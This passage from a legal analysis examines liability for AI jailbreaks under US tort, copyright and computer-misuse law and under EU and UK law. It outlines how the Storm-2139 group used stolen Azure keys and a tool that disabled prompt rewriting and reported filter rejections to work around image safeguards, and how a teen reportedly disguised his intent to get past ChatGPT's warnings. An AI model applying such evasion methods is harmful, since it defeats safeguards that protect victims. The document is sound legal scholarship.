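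A claimant can argue that the developer should have foreseen the jailbreak. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend under which a third person's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if it was unforeseeable. They add that warnings from experts and from AI companies make serious misuse of AI look foreseeable. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, which makes it hard for them to argue that they could not have foreseen it.

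Under Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third person's act, even a crime, does not relieve a defendant of liability if the risk of that act is what made the defendant negligent. The main reason to add safeguards to a model is that some users will try to misuse it. If every user who got past the safeguards were a superseding cause, a developer could never be liable for making them too weak.

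The reply is less convincing when the jailbreak was new. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events, so rewording a familiar trick shouldn't change the result. But a method that no tester had imagined helps the developer, mainly in arguing that it didn't breach its duty of care, because reasonable care doesn't require a defence against an attack nobody knew was possible.

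Judges also have some freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and say courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Courts are more likely to do this if the user spent three weeks on an elaborate deception than if he pasted in a prompt from a public forum.

### Defective design and product misuse

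A design-defect claim concerns the product rather than the care its maker took. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product. In case C, that could be the same model with the extra filter, so the court would weigh much the same benefits and drawbacks as in a negligence claim. A chatbot that refused every question about computer security would not be a reasonable alternative, because many people need those answers to protect their networks.

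Some states also ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test suits a toaster that catches fire better than a jailbreak, because the hacker in case C got what he wanted from the model and the company he attacked was not a consumer of it. Ramakrishnan criticises product liability for concentrating on consumers and finished products when the fault may lie in a company's procedures. If an employee ignores a flagged account, for example, the fault is not really in the model's design.

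Product liability also requires a product, and state courts have not clearly settled whether software is one. They have more often treated it as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway was willing to treat a chatbot app as a product insofar as the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The EU's new product liability directive, by contrast, expressly covers software.

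The usual defence is that a manufacturer is generally not liable for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. A jailbreak is misuse, but it is foreseeable, and in most states foreseeable misuse does not defeat the claim by itself. The developer of an open-weight model has a better argument if somebody retrained the model to remove its refusals, because that person changed the product, whereas a jailbreak prompt leaves the model as the developer supplied it.

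### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known use of the misuse defence in a chatbot case is in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in San Francisco that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they plead defective design and failure to warn, each in strict liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market, cutting months of planned safety evaluation to a week.

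OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable care. It also said that if anything could be called a cause of Adam's death, it was partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted by Futurism). According to Gizmodo, OpenAI pointed to its rules against using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claims that the model directed him to support more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

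If that account is right, Adam's conduct would fit the definition of a jailbreak, but that would not necessarily excuse OpenAI. The 100 referrals suggest that the safeguards worked to some extent, but also that the system repeatedly detected a possible danger and let the conversations continue. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer should be answerable if it failed to adopt readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of a user's distress.

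The terms of use are weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. PC Gamer reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the company's response "disturbing" and was amazed that it would rely on the terms. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm shows that OpenAI expected some people to try it, which undermines its claim that such use was "unforeseeable". The terms would help even less against a third party that never agreed to them, such as the hacked company in case C.

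The 2026 rulings have been mostly about procedure. A California judge grouped *Raine* with similar lawsuits. There were twelve in June, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes OpenAI's liability as still undecided.

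Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. OpenAI wanted the federal lawsuit over his death to wait for the state lawsuit over hers, but Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent or ChatGPT was defective. The state case may be more useful for jailbreak law than *Raine*, because Adams was the victim of another person's use of the model.

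### Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if the developer had been careful. Ramakrishnan argues that this would go much too far when users misuse a model. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay merely for releasing a model that teaches well, and he is probably right.

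He calls the view that developers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". But he argues that negligence, unlike strict liability, lets a court distinguish a good programming teacher from a model released with no serious protection against hackers.

Ramakrishnan's main argument is that a developer that has to bear all the costs of misuse will make its model refuse too many requests, because it earns only part of the value the model creates. The rest goes to users and to people who never pay for it. His example is a question about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm will restrict its model's answers more than is good for everybody else.

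When existing refusals are stronger, the invented filter prevents $3 million of harm at a total cost of $5 million, so a negligence court would not require it. A strictly liable developer would install it anyway, because it would avoid $3 million in damages by spending $2 million of its own money, while security workers would lose the other $3 million. But under negligence, the developer can leave the filter out, the jailbreak still causes $4 million of harm a year, and the victims recover nothing from the developer.

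Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the AI work that benefits outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentives over whether the model answers a particular request. A subsidy for each useful but risky answer might change them, though it is hard to imagine a government agency running one.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when the damage could bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can cut the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. Under strict liability, the company can lose only its $5 billion, so the precautions and expected loss together cost it about $60 million, $75 million and $205 million respectively. It therefore chooses the $10 million option, which has the lowest total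 cost to the company but leaves the highest risk.

Under negligence, the $50 million option becomes the company's best choice if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because the company then expects to pay no damages. But if the court would accept only the $200 million option, the company still does better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. The $200 million option is worth its price to society, since it costs $150 million more than the $50 million option and prevents an expected $800 million more harm. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability in this example but doesn't solve the problem, which supports Ramakrishnan's view that AI also needs regulation before anything goes wrong.

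### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Under that rule, if rubble from a neighbour's blasting hits you, or his pet tiger bites you, he has to pay even if he took every reasonable precaution. Tech Policy Press has published a similar argument that some activities remain seriously dangerous even when everybody involved is careful.

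Jailbreaks give this argument some force, because nobody knows how to prevent all of them. A developer might take every precaution a court could reasonably require, and a user might still jailbreak the model and cause enormous damage. Under negligence law, the victims would then bear the loss, although the developer chose to release the model and profited from it. Weil argues that when scientists cannot predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

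Ramakrishnan argues that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that admitted it could not reduce a grave risk, and released the model anyway, might even face punitive damages. The argument is good in principle, but a judge or jury would have to find that a model used by millions of people should never have been released, and many would hesitate to do so.

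Existing law is a bigger obstacle for Weil. Courts usually apply the rule to people who carry out a dangerous activity, not to those who supply the means by selling them. In a jailbreak case, the developer looks more like someone who sells dynamite than someone who sets it off. The newer Third Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and powerful models are becoming more common.

A legislature could change these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone develop a bioweapon. Limiting the rule to catastrophes avoids most of the problems with programming lessons and medicine doses. But Ramakrishnan's bankruptcy objection is strongest for catastrophes, so a legislature that adopted the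 bill would probably also want to require insurance or minimum safeguards.

Others would choose the liability rule according to the type of harm. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use negligence for some AI harms and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) asks what kind of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Developers are often well placed to reduce the risk of jailbreaks, which favours holding them liable. Their ability to insure that risk is more doubtful. Ramakrishnan thinks general-purpose models have too many possible misuses for developers to insure against easily.

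Negligence seems the better rule for jailbreaks that cause ordinary losses, because good safeguards count in a developer's favour and victims can still challenge poor ones. The argument for strict liability is much stronger for a model that could help kill thousands of people, provided the developer can pay the damages.

### Differences between states

Tort law is mostly state law, so a developer's liability could differ from state to state. States already disagree about whether gun makers can be liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement about AI misuse. States may also disagree about whether a model is a product, how to judge whether its design is defective, and whether a victim can recover for purely financial or emotional harm.

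Legislatures have settled only small parts of this question. California now bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but that rule doesn't cover the argument that a human user was to blame. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

California's courts will probably produce many of the early rulings, because so many of the lawsuits are there. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that, in July 2026, lawyers for the families expected the number to reach 50 or more. Those rulings won't bind courts in other states, and most tort claims settle before judgment. For some years, one hospital might get its claim to a jury while another, attacked with the same jailbreak in a different state, has its case dismissed at the start.

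## Moving the blame to the person who jailbreaks

A developer that loses a negligence case pays for harm that a user chose to cause, so it has reason to put as much of the blame as it can on the user. In comments to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, quoted by Blaze Media, OpenAI wrote that the analysis of an infringing output "starts with the user", even when the user has deliberately evaded its guardrails. Developers write the same idea into their contracts, and Microsoft has gone to court to argue that bypassing its safeguards is itself unlawful.

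### What the terms forbid

A 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Microsoft forbids its customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) in the Storm-2139 case. That wording could apply to almost any software, and a user might argue that a model's refusal is not a technical limitation. But Microsoft's code of conduct also bans sexually explicit content, so the user in case B would break the rules however he obtained the picture.

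Other providers' terms may be stricter or looser. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that they varied substantially.

A developer can close the account of a user who breaks these terms. It could also sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show what a single jailbreak had cost it.

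The terms matter more between companies. Microsoft's agreement makes a business customer responsible whenever its end users break the rules. The code of conduct also requires customers to test their applications thoroughly and set "strong technical limits on inputs and outputs". A company that builds a chatbot on Azure therefore accepts much of the responsibility for jailbreaks of a model it did not train.

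### When a promise to cover copyright claims lapses

Some providers offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover them against copyright claims over a model's output. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, extend one to customers that use its models through its programming interface (API). The indemnity does not apply if the customer or its end users knew, or should have known, that the output infringed or was likely to infringe, or if either of them disabled, ignored or did not use relevant filtering or safety features.

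Suppose the user in case A reached the model through a tutoring app, and the novelist sues the company that runs the app. Even if that company left every filter on and knew nothing about the jailbreak, OpenAI could refuse to pay because of what the user did, since the exceptions cover end users as well as customers. The company could argue that a user who talks a model out of a refusal hasn't "ignored" a safety feature, but it would be much harder to deny that he should have known a recent novel was under copyright.

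The exception is fair to a customer that switches off the filters to infringe. It is harsh on the tutoring company, which can screen its users and add its own filter but cannot retrain the model. When a user has defeated safeguards that OpenAI designed, the company most needs the promise and OpenAI has the best grounds for withdrawing it.

Microsoft makes a similar promise, the Customer Copyright Commitment. According to its complaint, customers could choose whether to use its filters for jailbreak attempts and for known text and code, but might need the code filter to qualify for the commitment. A customer that turned off the code filter to get faster or less restricted answers could therefore lose the commitment's protection.

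### Victims who never agreed

None of this binds the novelist, the woman in the picture or the hacked company, because a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI and a customer can decide which of them will ultimately pay a judgment, but their contract cannot take away the victim's claim. Some providers also require users to reimburse them for claims the users cause, but this is worth little if the user is anonymous or has no money.

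With more than a billion people using AI, many victims will have accounts of their own, and a developer might argue that they accepted its limits on liability when they signed up. Depending on the wording of the terms, a court could reasonably find that they cover the novelist's own use of the chatbot, not the stranger's use that gave rise to her claim.

The terms are still useful to a developer as evidence. *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*, by Beach, Getzelman and Webb, warns service providers that their contracts and user agreements may become evidence that they encouraged infringement. A clause against bypassing safeguards is evidence that the developer did not encourage it. Even patchy enforcement of the clause may be enough, as it was for Cox. The clause is less helpful in a negligence case, where it is also evidence that the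 developer foresaw jailbreaking.

### Whether a refusal controls access to a work

If jailbreaking were unlawful in itself, a developer could present itself as another victim of the user. The most obvious statute to try is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. It also bans trafficking in tools designed mainly for that purpose. (The safe harbour is in Section 512 of the same act.)

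The damages can be large because they run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. In April 2026 a New York court awarded Spotify and three record companies $322 million against the pirate site Anna's Archive. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* reports that about $22 million of this was for infringement and the rest was for circumvention.

Under the statute, a measure controls access if it ordinarily requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is a simple example. In December 2025 Judge Stein considered a much weaker measure, robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's operator wants automated crawlers to avoid. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler had copied its articles despite the file.

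Stein dismissed the claim. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman, he compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, because a crawler can reach the pages simply by ignoring the request, and he said that ignoring it is not circumvention. Ziff Davis then proposed a new version of the claim, arguing that reputable crawlers follow the file by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured its own to bypass it. Stein rejected that version three days after the first ruling, reasoning that on Ziff Davis's own account, the file stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it.

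Unlike a sign, a model's refusal withholds the novel whether or not the user cooperates, and the user has to do something to get past it. The statute defines circumvention to include acts that "avoid" or "bypass" a measure, which describes a jailbreak quite well. The robots.txt ruling therefore does not settle the question in the jailbreaker's favour.

But a refusal has a different weakness as an access control. Unlike a password, it does not let in people who have the owner's permission, since a model that refuses to recite a novel refuses everybody. The novelist has not authorised any information or process that would give access to the text, and she usually had no part in setting up the refusal. Music publishers could make a better argument about Claude, because Anthropic's guardrails against reproducing lyrics are part of a court-approved agreement with them. But those guardrails exist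 to prevent copying and do not let authorised readers in.

Section 1201 has another provision, for measures that prevent copying, which better fits an output filter that blocks long passages from a book. However, that provision bans only trafficking in tools. If it applied, the seller of a program made to defeat the filter could be liable, but the user in case A would not be liable under Section 1201 for using the program.

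A seller might try to rely on *Cox*, since a general jailbreak tool has lawful uses. Beach and colleagues report that in *Yout v. RIAA*, an appeal about circumvention, Yout relied on the Supreme Court's test for tailored services in *Cox*. The RIAA, the recording industry's trade body, replied that *Cox* concerns liability under the common law, not a ban that Congress wrote. The RIAA seems to have the better argument, because Section 1201 makes trafficking in circumvention tools unlawful in itself and has its own test of what a tool is for.

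In cases B and C, the jailbreak does not give the user access to anyone's novel or song. The developer could argue that its own software is the protected work, but a customer who types a jailbreak into a chatbot already has permission to use that software.

### Jailbreaking as computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, also covers people who are allowed to use a computer but exceed their permitted access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a police database. Although his purpose was forbidden, the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database.

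By that reasoning, a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot from his own account has broken the terms but has probably not hacked the developer. The developer could answer that, under *Van Buren*, it is still illegal to enter parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, and that the chatbot's safeguards mark off such a part. This argument is weak in case A, where the novel comes out of the same model the user may lawfully question. It would be stronger if a jailbreak made an AI agent open another customer's files.

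The user in case C commits computer misuse anyway by entering the victim's network, so proving that the jailbreak was also a crime might not change much in a negligence case.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft's case is the best-known attempt to use these laws against people who bypass an AI model's safeguards, but it depends heavily on theft. According to the complaint, the defendants stole several customers' API keys, the long passwords that let a customer's software use Azure. They used the keys with a program called de3u, which sent requests for images through an intermediary server. The program was also designed to stop Azure from rewriting users' prompts and to report when a filter had rejected one. Microsoft says this helped the defendants work out how to get past the filters, and that they generated thousands of harmful images.

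The complaint makes seven claims. The last column considers somebody who jailbreaks a model from his own account, without stealing anything.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Would it work without the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering its computers with stolen keys | Probably not |
| Section 1201, circumvention | Getting past the key system and the content filters to reach its software | Only if the filters count as access controls |
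| Section 1201, trafficking | Supplying tools made for that purpose | Only against a supplier, and only if the filters count |
| Trademark law | Spreading images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source | Possibly |
| Racketeering law | Running an organised scheme of fraud with stolen credentials | Unlikely |
| Trespass to chattels | Burdening its computers without permission | Doubtful |
| Interference with contracts | Draining the accounts of paying customers | No |

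Microsoft bases its Section 1201 claims mainly on the keys, which are a conventional lock. It lists the filtering software among the copyrighted works it wants to protect, but only one sentence of the circumvention claim alleges that the defendants got round the filters. Microsoft also sued three users who had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, which makes sense only if unauthorised access was enough for liability. For each of the two Section 1201 claims, Microsoft says it could recover statutory damages for at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

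The lawsuit quickly led to the seizure of the group's website under a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. In February 2025, Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the United States and abroad. It had traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible prosecutions. Some people in the group's online channels retaliated by posting personal information about Microsoft's lawyers.

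Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which covers cases up to June 2026, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue. It records arrests or prison sentences in some of the company's other cases but none in this one, and no court appears to have given a final judgment. Microsoft obtained the early orders before naming any defendants, so they are weak evidence of whether its claims would succeed against a defendant who contested them, and weaker still as evidence about ordinary jailbreaks.

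### People who test models in good faith

Researchers who look for weaknesses in a model use many of the same methods as people who want to exploit them, so a law against jailbreaking could deter the people who would report a jailbreak to the developer. In a letter to the Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for security research, cited an open letter from more than 350 AI researchers and professionals. The signatories said that fear of legal trouble was discouraging independent research.

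Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from the ban on circumvention. Researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, supported enabling such research. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that its legal conditions are more likely than not met. The Council pointed out that in earlier rounds the Office had not required proof that anyone had sued or threatened a researcher.

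The Office denied the exemption in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter concluded that companies' control over their own platforms, rather than Section 1201, caused the researchers' difficulties. An official at the Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

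That reasoning gave researchers part of what they wanted. The Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that common AI research methods do not violate Section 1201, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the clarification. The clarification is probably more useful than an exemption, because these exemptions expire unless renewed and cannot excuse trafficking in tools. But a court could disagree with the Office, and the clarification would not help a researcher who used someone else's key.

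If a prompt that gets round a model's refusal does not circumvent an access control, that also helps people with worse motives than measuring memorisation, such as getting a novel for free.

Perlmutter's explanation does not protect researchers who break the terms of use. A clause that forbids bypassing safety measures applies to careful testers as well as criminals unless the developer makes an exception, and losing an account can end a research project. Developers could remove much of this risk by promising not to ban or sue people who test their models responsibly and report what they find. They would have to define responsible testing narrowly enough that the user in case C could not qualify just by calling himself a researcher.

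## The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since *Cox*, a company in the United States can know that its users are infringing copyright, do little about it and still avoid contributory liability. In the European Union, the same inaction can make the company an infringer. EU law also has a safe harbour for material that users supply, but an AI developer has to show that its model's output counts as such material, as under Section 512.

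### Hosting under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, a company that stores information provided by users is not liable for illegal material unless it knows about the material. In a claim for damages, it can also be liable if it knows of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has either kind of knowledge, it must promptly remove the material or block access to it. The rule covers every kind of illegal content, including pirated novels and fake sexual pictures. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that Article 6 still allows a court to order a company to end or prevent an infringement.

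Article 8 bars authorities from requiring intermediaries to monitor everything they store or to search actively for illegal activity. Article 7 lets a company search voluntarily and in good faith without losing its protection for doing so, but the company must act on what it finds.

A host loses the safe harbour if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay played such a role if it helped sellers promote their offers or improve the offers' presentation. The DSA's preamble also rules out protection for information that comes from the provider itself.

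That makes it hard for a developer to count as a host when its model writes the output, because the user provides only the prompt. Munich's regional court considered a similar question in May 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked several publishers to other companies' shady practices. Google argued that it was a host under the DSA, PPC Land reports. The court, LG München I (2026), held that the summaries were Google's own content and that the safe harbour did not apply.

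According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the court reasoned that an overview is a new account, with claims that appear in none of the pages it cites. Google could also have checked the overview against those pages, but PPC Land reports that it did not, even after the publishers complained by letter, email and Google's online form.

Article 6 depends on who provided the information, not on whose idea it was. That weakens a developer's argument that a jailbreak is different because the unlawful idea comes from the user, whereas nobody had tricked Google's system into making those claims. As in the United States, the developer's strongest claim to the safe harbour is probably for a picture that a user chooses to display in a public gallery.

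### When a platform infringes by failing to act

A company that loses the safe harbour is liable only if the claimant also shows that the company infringed. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice decided when a platform infringes through what its users upload. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings by the singer Sarah Brightman, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-hosting company Cyando over medical textbooks.

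The Court held that a platform does not normally communicate its users' uploads to the public, which is one of the acts that copyright reserves to the owner. It does so if it goes beyond merely providing the platform, for example in one of these ways:

- It knows that a particular work is unlawfully available and does not promptly remove it.
- It knows, or ought to know, that users infringe in general, and does not use the technology that a reasonably diligent operator would use to counter infringement "credibly and effectively".
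- It helps select the infringing material, provides tools specifically intended for unlawful sharing, or knowingly promotes such sharing.

The last of these resembles inducement and tailoring in US law. The other two have had no equivalent in US contributory liability since *Cox*. Cox itself might still have won in Europe, because the DSA has a separate safe harbour for companies that only transmit data.

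The judgment applied the law as it stood before a 2019 directive set stricter rules for large sharing sites such as YouTube, so it now matters more for other services. If courts extended it to chatbots, the developer in case A would risk liability if it knew that users were extracting novels and had not added the output filter that a diligent competitor would have added.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour in November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what the lyrics, chorus or first verse of a named song were. The models answered without searching the web.

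The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was copying. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. Under German law, whoever controls the act of copying is responsible for it, an idea borrowed from criminal law. OpenAI had that control because it had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them, while a user who typed a short question had only triggered the process.

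OpenAI compared itself to the provider of an online radio recorder, whose customers count as the makers of the recordings. This is the German version of the *Cablevision* argument, and the court rejected it because OpenAI's models had supplied the content. The court also refused to compare OpenAI to a hosting platform. It said OpenAI would have been responsible even under the test from *YouTube and Cyando*, because OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised text.

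A jailbreak could change the result. The court said that control of the act might pass from the developer to the user if the user had "provoked" the output. It did not define provocation or decide a case about it, but a user who gets around a refusal to obtain a particular novel seems a strong example. The user could then be the copier, and the developer would be liable for the copy only as a participant, which requires intent under German law. The user might also be able to rely on Germany's private copying exception, which the court denied to OpenAI because it is a company.

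Some of GEMA's tests were less simple than the court's description suggests. Its lawyers used custom versions of ChatGPT with instructions that called the chatbot an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. That isn't a jailbreak, because there was no refusal to overcome, but it is more than an ordinary user would do. The court still treated the results as OpenAI's act, which suggests that a user who gives the model a little encouragement has not provoked the output.

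The user's provocation would not affect a claim over a copy in the model's parameters, because the developer made that copy. The jailbreak may help the novelist prove that the copy exists. A developer in Germany could therefore avoid responsibility for the output and still be held liable for the copy in the model.

OpenAI appealed, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. If the ruling stands, OpenAI owes damages and risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the court's order. According to Conventus Law, the court accepted that removing text from a trained model is difficult but still left it to providers to prevent further infringements. Output filters would satisfy only part of the order, because it also covers the copies inside the models.

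### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice may soon give an answer for the whole EU in *Like Company v. Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach it. A court in Budapest referred the case in April 2025, and the Court held a hearing in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

One of Like Company's Hungarian news websites reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and a user asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini's answer included the exact dimensions of a pool that the article had never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company relies on an EU right that lets press publishers control the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the article.

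One of the Hungarian court's questions is close to the problem in case A. In the text IE-Forum reproduces, the court asks whether the provider makes the copy when a user's instruction matches or refers to a publisher's text and the chatbot then displays that text.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed holding a provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter such use credibly and effectively, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The second condition closely follows the wording of *YouTube and Cyando*.

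Reciting novels is not inherent in the business of a general-purpose chatbot, so the outcome of case A under this test would depend on the developer's safeguards. "Effectively" can hardly mean "perfectly", since nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak. A developer would have a good defence against a claim over the output if its filter stopped ordinary requests and most known tricks, but not if it relied on refusal training alone and knew that users often got past it.

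The opinion is a mixed result for Google, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) treats it as a defeat. Szpunar would find an infringement only if the chatbot had accessed an article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or if its answer reproduced the article's wording recognisably enough to replace it. Rijo reports that Szpunar doubted whether the dolphin summary met that standard. Szpunar also thinks that EU law generally allows developers to train models on protected works, which might make it harder for a novelist to challenge the copy inside a model.

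Szpunar (2026) describes *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* as covering only one use of generative AI, in which a chatbot draws on articles from the web. A national court would have to decide whether to apply the same test to a book the model has memorised. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

### Authorisation and joint liability in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, a person infringes copyright by authorising someone else to infringe. The leading case, *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), concerned a hi-fi system with two tape decks that could copy cassettes at high speed. Amstrad advertised this feature, with a warning that some copying needed permission. The House of Lords held that Amstrad had not authorised infringement, because it had given its customers the power to copy but had not claimed to give them the right to do so. Amstrad also had no control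 over the machines once it had sold them.

Courts have been stricter with websites that help people find pirated files. In *Newzbin* (2010), the High Court considered, among other things, how much control the supplier kept and whether it had taken steps to prevent infringement. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* says those two factors will probably be the most important for AI tools, and gives effective filters on prompts and outputs as an example of such steps. It adds that no court has yet decided whether an AI provider authorises its users' infringements.

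The developer in case A keeps far more control than Amstrad did, but its model refused the request, and a refusal is hard to treat as permission. The developer's defence would be weaker if it had known of an easy jailbreak for months and ignored it. The novelist could then argue that the refusal had become a formality, much as a website's warning against piracy does not protect it if everything else on the site encourages piracy.

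A company can also be jointly liable if it helps someone commit a wrong as part of a common design (a shared plan to do the act). The UK Supreme Court said in *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd* (2015) that the help must be more than trivial, and added in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024) that the helper must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful. This rule applies to hacking as well as copyright. A developer that has trained its model to refuse an act can usually show that it had no shared plan with a user who got past the refusal.

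### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In the best-known British case, Getty Images v Stability AI, the court did not decide who is responsible when a user obtains an infringing picture. Getty sued Stability, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on its photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

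Getty's main remaining copyright claim was for "secondary infringement". In UK law, this means importing, selling or otherwise dealing in infringing copies while knowing, or having reason to believe, that they infringe, rather than being liable for somebody else's act. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK.

In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. She accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article" under the statute, but held that a model that does not contain a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty's watermark. On that claim, the judge refused to hold users responsible, who had no say in Stability's choice of training data.

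Much of the apparent conflict between this ruling and *GEMA*, decided a week later, comes from differences in the evidence. Clifford Chance notes that the English court had no evidence that the model had memorised any particular work, while the Munich court was shown near-complete lyrics. A novelist who could show an English court that a jailbreak recovers most of her book, as one did for *Harry Potter* in work by Ahmed and colleagues, would have a much better argument than Getty had that the model contains a copy.

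In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. The appeal concerns whether a model is itself an infringing copy. It does not address who is liable for a jailbreak, because Getty had dropped its copyright claim about outputs.

### The new Product Liability Directive

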